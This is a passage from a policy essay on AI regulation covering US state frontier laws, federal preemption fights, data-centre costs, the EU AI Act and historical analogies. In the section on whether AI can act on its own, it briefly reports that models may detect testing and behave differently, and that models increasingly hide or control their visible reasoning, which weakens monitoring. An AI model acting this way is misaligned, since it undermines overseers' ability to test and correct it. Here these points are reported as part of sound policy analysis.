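States can also act sooner than Congress and learn from one another. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to a count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Most were narrow. For example, 22 states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual imagery made without consent, and 17 states dealt with AI in political advertising. A bad law of this kind harms one state, and the others can avoid copying it.

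The case for national rules is strongest for the development of frontier models. A model costs a great deal to train and little to supply to one more customer, so developers sell the same one everywhere. Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the federal government already employs weapons experts that states could not easily match. But a mistake in national rules affects everyone, and Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing useful inventions.

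Congress has usually overridden state laws only after they began to multiply, and it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. For example, California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, but carmakers asked for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode the states but let California apply for permission to keep stricter rules, so carmakers had two standards to meet instead of as many as fifty.

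By contrast, Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in July 2016, and within a month Congress had replaced it with a much weaker national rule. About half the states had been considering similar laws, although most experts saw no extra danger in the food. Congress can therefore quickly override a state law that worries a national industry.

### Three state laws on frontier models

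California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The table draws mainly on a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
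| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1m | $3m for repeat violations | $3m for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires a licence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law has companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for the government to check, because companies know most about the risks. They expect the law to produce information for stronger rules later, but say California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

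The three state laws are so alike that comparing them will show little about which approach works best. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. The similarity also weakens the complaint that developers face conflicting rules. A developer can satisfy all three states by reporting every incident within the shortest deadline that applies, hiring an auditor and protecting whistleblowers. The extra paperwork costs money, but the rules would conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited.

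### A floor or a ceiling

A federal minimum, or floor, lets states set stricter rules than the national law, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would have to switch to 15 days under a ceiling. In a state that had no law, the 15-day rule would apply either way.

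A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, so supporters of a federal ceiling can fairly object that a floor does not create a single market. If a developer sells one model nationwide, the strictest large state may in effect write the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. But a ceiling makes everyone depend on Congress to keep the law up to date. Congress took 19 years to give the Interstate Commerce Commission clear power to set prices, and much longer to remove that power after trucks had weakened the railways' monopoly.

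Some compromises leave states a role. When Congress took over nutrition labels from the states, it wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. A ceiling can also expire after a few years, so that Congress has to renew it or let the states act again.

Floors are also hard to apply, because somebody must decide whether a state law is stronger. The House draft of June 2026 set a later deadline than New York's law but counted incidents even if nobody had been harmed. It also left out cases in which a model deceives its developer, which the state laws cover. New York's law was therefore stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Courts could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the stricter version of each duty, but developers would then have to follow a mixture of two laws.

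### The fight over preemption

In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop most state regulation of AI for ten years without putting a federal law in its place. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In November House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). They dropped the idea.

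President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 with two main measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The attorney general had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.

An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot itself cancel a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.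 EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority.

Pressure from Washington may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law anyway. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, which put duties on developers of AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and had tried to amend it in 2025.

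Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a narrower draft on 4 June. For three years, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. This included existing laws, so the draft went further than the "freeze" it is often called. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" the three frontier laws and override a California law on disclosing training data.

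OpenAI had proposed something similar two days earlier. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls the company's plan to copy state laws into federal law "reverse federalism". Safety groups disliked the trade. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

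Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a different clause and no three-year limit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the word "new" apparently does not protect existing laws.

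By September, Senate negotiators led by Majority Leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on their own draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, though the senators had published no text.

After the midterm elections, Trahan reversed her position. In her summary of 19 November, she calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Her new position suits the incoming Democratic House but makes the president less likely to sign a bill. If Congress and the president cannot agree, state laws will stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

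### What towns and states ask of data centres

People are more likely to notice a data centre under construction than to read a law on frontier AI. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes protests in El Paso, Texas, and Festus, Missouri, as well as conservative farmers organising against a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan. Two farmers in northern Kentucky refused $26 million for their land, according to Darbro. The *Open Letter on Data Centers from Farmers, Ranchers, Farm and Rural Organizations* (2026), published in April, warned about farmland, water and electricity bills.

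Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the administration to investigate whether China was secretly funding the opposition to data centres, a claim that a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called unsubstantiated. Supporters of data centres also have better arguments. The Washington Examiner's *Rural America was told 'learn to code'* points to property taxes, construction jobs and a stronger local grid. The tax revenue may last for years, but most of the construction jobs end when the building opens.

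Rising electricity bills are the clearest reason for states to step in. The Nation (2026) reports that Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, raised household rates by 50% to pay for equipment needed to meet growing demand. Data centres drove much of that demand, but utilities also raise rates because of inflation, ageing lines and wildfire protection. In 2025 Oregon became one of only four states to make data centres cover rising utility costs.

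Ohio's regulators chose a different safeguard that year, requiring new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Suppose a utility builds lines to serve a data centre, the lines cost $12 million a year for twelve years, and the data centre closes after four. Without a long contract, other customers could owe the remaining $96 million.

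In September the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of new power, but not to adopt the idea, according to the Associated Press. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centres.

Towns can use planning rules to limit noise from data centers, protect water supplies or keep the buildings away from homes. But a developer can often go to the next town, just as railways could choose between towns that offered them subsidies. A statewide minimum would make it harder for companies to play towns off against each other. Neither kind of rule would make an AI model safer. Schneier and Sanders also worry, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), that the focus on buildings distracts people from the companies' wealth and political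 influence.

### Votes and campaign money

Voters broadly agree that AI needs tighter control, and even most Republicans wanted it in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026. But people who tell a pollster this may still vote based on prices or immigration. In another Ipsos poll, which City Journal cites, most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI.

The November midterms are therefore weak evidence of a mandate. Democrats won the House, but the president's party has lost House seats in almost every midterm since the Second World War. The result matters more for who controls committees and hearings than for what it shows about voters' views on AI.

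AI companies and investors have tried to influence those choices directly. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safety rules. The effect of such spending is hard to measure, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway. Even if it changes no election results, it may deter legislators elsewhere from sponsoring a similar law if they see what happened to Bores.

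### Does AI need a Grange?

*AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) recommends the farmers' movement of the 1870s as a model, particularly its belief that decisions should be made close to the people they affect. *The Nation* similarly compares opponents of data centres to the Populists, who fought the railways later in the century.

Oliver Kelley, a clerk in the federal Department of Agriculture, founded the Grange with several colleagues in 1867. It peaked at roughly 850,000 members in about 1875. Local granges held lectures and dinners, admitted women as full members, and pooled orders for machinery so that farmers could buy it more cheaply. These benefits gave people a reason to join even if they expected their neighbours to do the political work. The Grange officially stayed out of party politics, so members often formed separate clubs and parties to fight elections.

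The Grange's best-known victories, the Granger laws, came quickly but mostly did not last. Some granges lost a lot of money trying to make their own farm machines, and by 1880 the movement had only about 125,000 members. It later recovered and helped win free mail delivery to farms, which began in 1896.

Farmers in a town with one railway all wanted a lower freight rate, and all would gain from it. AI's critics have less in common. A homeowner may be satisfied if a data centre moves to another county, but that doesn't help an illustrator who has lost work to image generators. A safety campaigner wants better tests, while a construction worker may want the data centre built. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that local coalitions have succeeded by crossing party lines, and that national politicians could split them by making the issue partisan.

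Electricity customers are the closest equivalent to the Grange's farmers. They pay the same utility, cannot easily leave it, and would all benefit if data centres paid more of its costs. An organisation built around power bills could last, especially if it also helped members save money, but they might lose interest once their bills fell.

A mass movement also seems less necessary for safety rules than for rules about prices and wealth. Parliament acted on railway brakes within weeks of the Armagh collision, and Congress passed the car safety Act of 1966 after a book, a scandal and hearings. Victims had no organisation like the Grange in either case. Taxing AI companies or breaking them up would impose large and certain financial losses on powerful opponents, so supporters would probably need an organisation that could keep up the pressure for years.

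### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the main binding law on general-purpose models. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and duties on companies that supply these models took effect a year later. Developers must keep technical documents, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-weight developers are exempt from some of these duties.

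The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must then tell the European Commission about the model, test it with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is:

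3% × $20 billion = $600 million

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Neither California's law nor the European one requires approval before release, but the European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model afterwards. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the European law.

The EU has delayed another large part of the Act. Rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, the date is August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed were late, as often happens when regulators promise detailed standards by a fixed date, and many companies had asked for more time.

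The Act also generally prevents member countries from adding their own restrictions on matters it covers, because it is partly meant to support a single European market. But countries may give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

It is too early to say whether the Act has reduced any harm. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatures do not show whether the models became safer, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

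### What treaties have managed

Telegraph lines reached Europe's borders before countries had common rules for sending messages across them. At some crossings, a clerk had to write out an incoming telegram and hand it to a colleague from the other country, who sent it on. In 1865 twenty states signed a convention in Paris that adopted Morse code for international messages, simplified prices and gave everyone the right to send telegrams abroad. Governments kept the right to stop any message they thought dangerous. Britain, whose telegraphs were privately owned, joined only after nationalising them.

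The Paris motor convention of 1909 was similarly limited. Countries agreed to accept one another's certificates for cars and drivers, to use four common warning signs, and to mark cars with letters showing which country they came from. Visiting drivers still had to obey local traffic laws. More than a century later, the side of the road people drive on varies by country, and American and European safety standards for new cars differ.

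These treaties worked because a country that ignored the common rules mainly hurt itself. A limit on AI development would be harder to maintain. The table gives made-up scores for how well one country does.

| | Both countries comply | Only this country breaks the rule | Both break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common telegraph code | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on AI training | 8 | 10 | 4 |

If two countries agree to limit AI, each does better by cheating while the other complies, though both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Such an agreement therefore needs inspections, unlike a shared telegraph code, which no country gains by leaving. Large data centres are hard to hide and depend on chips from a few manufacturers, so inspectors could count the centres or the chips. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method or a stolen copy of a model's weights.

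Governments could more easily agree on a common format for incident reports or accept one another's test results, much as they did with drivers' certificates. The United States, Britain and the EU have already signed a broader treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. It commits them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, but gives each country considerable freedom in dealing with private companies, which build almost all frontier models.

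## Is AI too fast or too different for these precedents to apply?

People who doubt that railways or cars hold lessons for AI usually say that AI is moving too fast or is too unlike earlier machines. The claim about speed is easier to check, because historians know roughly when governments acted. The table uses American dates.

| Technology | First commercial use | Early state rule | Gap in years | First major national safety law | Gap in years |
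|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1830 | 1839 | 9 | 1893 | 63 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1884 | 2 | 1970 (workplaces only) | 88 |
| Cars | 1896 | 1901 | 5 | 1966 | 70 |
| AI, counted from ChatGPT | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | None yet | 4 so far |
| AI, counted from early business software | 1980 | 2018 | 38 | None yet | 46 so far |

Even the older dates depend on judgement. Blackwell's synopsis of *The Act to Regulate Commerce and Supplemental Acts* places the first state board of railway commissioners in Rhode Island in June 1839, while *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, Frazier's brief for the James Madison Institute, places it in New Hampshire in 1844. Some cities acted before their states. Chicago, for example, was licensing drivers by 1899. The 1893 railway law covered little beyond brakes and couplers. Federal officials gained broad authority over all areas of railway safety only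 in 1970, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*. Counting to 1970 instead of 1893 would lengthen the national delay from 63 years to 140.

The starting date matters even more for AI. In 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, a program that people in the field called AI, to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. State rules on automated decisions began with California in 2018, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That is a delay of 38 years, far longer than the states took to regulate the older technologies. Three years passed between ChatGPT's release and California's frontier law. ChatGPT is the fairer starting point for frontier models, since XCON followed rules that people had written by hand. The earlier date makes more sense for software that screens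 job applicants.

Neither date shows when a government had good reason to act. McDonald dates the first American railway death to June 1831, when a fireman held down a noisy safety valve and the boiler exploded, but one death was little reason for a national law. Measured from the first clear public warning, Congress took 22 years to act on railways (1871 to 1893) and 43 years to act on cars (1923 to 1966). The comparable warnings for frontier AI, from developers about biological weapons, date from 2025, less than two years ago.

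Lawmakers did not always take long to regulate new technologies. Britain's Parliament appointed railway inspectors ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, and passed an electricity law one year after the first public supply. It set speed limits for road engines 25 years before Benz patented his car. The EU's AI Act became law 20 months after ChatGPT appeared, although the European Commission had proposed it in 2021 and lawmakers had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models later.

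Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, give one reason why governments regulated some technologies sooner than others. Governments tended to act early when a technology used something that people had to share, such as a road or the airwaves. Countries met to agree rules for radio in 1906, ten years after Marconi demonstrated it. Congress left telephones unregulated until 1910, 34 years after Bell's patent, because anyone could in principle put up another wire. Governments now demand approval in advance mainly where safety or security is at stake, so early rules for AI would have to be justified on those grounds.

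### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known wording, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the smog over Los Angeles. When a chemist traced it to car exhaust in the 1950s, much of the city already depended on driving.

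*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions change more slowly than technology. Rules can therefore come late even when everyone agrees about the harm.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, say that people who cite it often neglect them. He wanted societies to keep several technologies available, to prefer ones that tolerate mistakes, and to choose many small units over a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is developing in the opposite direction, but its customers can still follow his advice. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI supplier, or make sure it can switch to another.

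*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of later experience and finds it less severe than it sounds. Regulators often understood the harm even when the machine was new, because a new engine still emits familiar gases. They understood less about how a nuclear reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Regulators struggled more when the harm arose in a way nobody had known about, as when chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans turned out to destroy ozone. They also struggled when one name covered many different activities, and the article gives AI as an example.

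AI therefore presents several different problems. Chatbot fraud is a familiar harm done with a new technology. Training a frontier model is more like running a nuclear reactor, because only a few companies do it and nobody understands the risks well.

### Wait for evidence, or act on warnings?

Frazier concludes from the history of steamboats and railways that regulation should come after a technology has been deployed and its results measured. As steamboats spread, the cost of sending 100 pounds of goods upstream from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5 in 1815 to 25 cents in 1860. Frazier thinks stricter early rules might have prevented many of the small experiments behind that fall. When a government does regulate, he wants it to target a proven harm and consider giving the law an expiry date.

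Frazier's own figures show the harm done while Congress waited. About 2,400 people had died in steamboat accidents by 1838, when Congress passed its first safety law, and explosions had killed about 3,500 by the time it passed a better one in 1852. Frazier blames the 1838 Act for regulating engineers instead of boilers, but it did require boiler inspections, although it set no test for them. He also argues that nobody can know whether earlier rules would have done more good, since more expensive boat travel might have pushed people onto horses, which also killed people. That is fair, but the same uncertainty applies to his claim that waiting was worthwhile.

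In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, recommends regulating what a technology does instead of the technology itself. A law against biased lending, for example, can apply whether a person or a model turns down the loan. This is sensible advice for most uses of AI, but his railway history is less sound. He writes that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches, but Britain's 1889 Act did cover switches, and the rules on equipment worked better than most attempts to control rates.

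Bommasani and colleagues favor acting on credible warnings before the harm occurs. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause enormous damage. Their main example is the internet, which its designers built for a small, trusted community. Researchers were already documenting computer crime and calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was only supposed to count the machines online, but it copied itself out of control and infected between 5% and 10% of them within a day. When the network then opened to business, it still had many of its old weaknesses, which had become much harder to remove. But the same early design also made the internet enormously useful, so it is hard to say how much of that usefulness should have been given up for security.

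Their other main examples, tobacco and fossil fuels, involve companies that knew about a danger and hid it. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. These cases support making companies disclose what they know, which is most of what Bommasani and colleagues recommend, but are weaker evidence for restricting a product whose danger nobody has established.

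The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Frazier's method depends on measuring harm, and he admits that governments in the steamboat era were poorly equipped to do so. Early rules on testing and incident reports would supply the measurements he wants. The main dispute is about harm so serious that a government must not let it happen even once.

### Testing the claimed differences

#### AI improves faster

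Steamboats also improved quickly, and the freight rate to Louisville fell by 60% between 1815 and 1820, but AI is improving faster. In April 2026 a model for the first time beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no defenders at work. Those eight months are less than half the 18 months that would pass before most of the draft SAFE AI Act took effect.

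Progress may also be speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text they had not seen had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

AI changes so quickly that a rule naming a particular test or threshold may be out of date before it takes effect. That speed is also a reason to give an agency staff and legal powers early, because officials can rewrite a test in weeks but need much longer to set up a new agency.

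#### Every industry can use it

Like electricity, AI is used across many industries, so its breadth is probably the weakest of the claimed differences from earlier technologies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that AI mostly changes activities that existing authorities already cover, unlike space travel or the early internet. This breadth is a reason not to write a single law for every use of AI, but rules for the few companies that train frontier models do not depend on how many industries buy the models.

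#### It can act on its own

The Morris worm of 1988 already showed that software can do damage its author neither wanted nor could stop. AI agents can also choose their own methods, and they are harder to test than older machines such as boilers because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

One remedy is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that this is becoming less reliable because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

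This weakens confidence in any rule that depends on a safety test, including a licence. It also gives governments a reason to act while people can still read some of a model's reasoning. For example, governments could require developers to show that they can monitor a model before giving it more freedom.

#### Nobody can withdraw a published copy

Collingridge thought that controlling a technology became slow and costly over time. Publishing an AI model's weights removes most of that control on the day of release. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) notes that even nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this kind of release.

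Models that run only on the developer's servers are easier to correct after release, so a law could reasonably require more evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model online.

#### The harm may be permanent

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new product causes $5 billion of damage a year. A safety rule that prevents the damage costs $1 billion a year. After five years, engineers will know whether the danger is real and can remove it at little cost. The expected costs, leaving out interest, are:

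Rule now: 5 × $1bn = $5bn

Wait, if the damage stops after five years: 10% × 5 × $5bn = $2.5bn

Wait, if the damage continues for 50 years: 10% × 50 × $5bn = $25bn

Waiting costs less than the rule if the government can stop the damage later, but five times as much if it cannot. This is the strongest argument for early action. It applies only to harms that could be permanent, such as the escape of an engineered disease, and not to those that can be corrected, such as bad tax advice from an AI model.

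*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments later resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. That does not prove that the rules were necessary or that the original risk was small. Governments paid for much of this research and could attach conditions to the money, but private investors pay for most frontier AI.

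#### Countries are competing to build it

A country that required better train brakes lost little if its neighbours did not, but a government may fear that caution on AI will let a rival get ahead. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The risk is particularly high when the competitors are closely matched.

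National rules can still be useful when countries are rivals. The United States regulated its nuclear power stations throughout the Cold War. But one country's rules can't prevent a catastrophe that starts in another, so rivalry is a reason to be less confident that national rules will protect against the worst harms. Rivalry matters much less for rules on fraud or electricity bills.

#### Regulators learn from the companies they regulate

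Regulators have known less than the companies they oversee since the time of the railway commissions, but the gap is wider with AI because developers know about a new model months before anyone else does. This strengthens the case for early disclosure and for protecting staff who report dangers. It is also a reason to be less confident in detailed rules on how to build a model, since officials would rely on developers to tell them what to write.

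### Will AI spread slowly anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the speed of AI research is a poor guide to how quickly AI will affect society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new model changes little until companies build products on it and reorganise their work, which can take decades. Electricity is one of their examples. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1919. The switch was slow because owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. If AI follows the same path, governments will have time to watch and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to make society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks, instead of restricting who may build models.

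Evidence from ordinary businesses partly supports them. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Frazier cites a Census survey in which fewer than 2% of businesses used it to produce goods. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. But daily use at work is rising. Frazier's brief cites a Gallup figure of 9% of employees, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports 16% for the third quarter.

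AI is spreading much faster inside the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at research tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Faster research could produce more capable models long before most offices have reorganised around the existing ones.

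Slow adoption is therefore reassuring about jobs and tax revenue, but much less so about misuse. One attacker with one capable model can carry out a cyberattack without waiting for the economy to reorganise. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the UK institute's hardest network, did so at a median cost of $168.

### The nuclear comparison and the misuse of analogies

Politicians often choose historical comparisons badly. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied American decisions about Vietnam and found that leaders picked comparisons for their surface similarities and kept them even when the evidence contradicted them. In 1965 most of President Johnson's advisers reasoned from the Korean War and gave little weight to France's defeat in Vietnam eleven years earlier.

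The nuclear comparison is especially easy to misuse because people can mean the atomic bomb, power stations or arms treaties. Hatz found that authors usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do global harm. But governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Uranium is also a physical material that inspectors can detect, and people agreed far more about the nuclear danger after Hiroshima than they do about the danger of AI.

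These differences are reasons against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Under some of the proposals Hatz reviewed, inspectors would track AI chips instead of software. Tracking chips seems more practical, although they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is still useful, partly as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead. According to one study she reviewed, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Her sample may make the comparison look better than it is, because she chose works that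 set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough.

In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive comparison and prefers the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to map human DNA. Its American funders set aside part of the budget to study ethical and legal questions. They could do this because they were paying for the research, so the project is a better model for public AI laboratories than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

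Narrow comparisons are safer than broad ones. The steamboat law of 1838 is a useful warning about vague inspections, even if AI is unlike a boiler in every other way. But it doesn't help much in deciding how often to replace an AI test, because boilers did not change from one month to the next.
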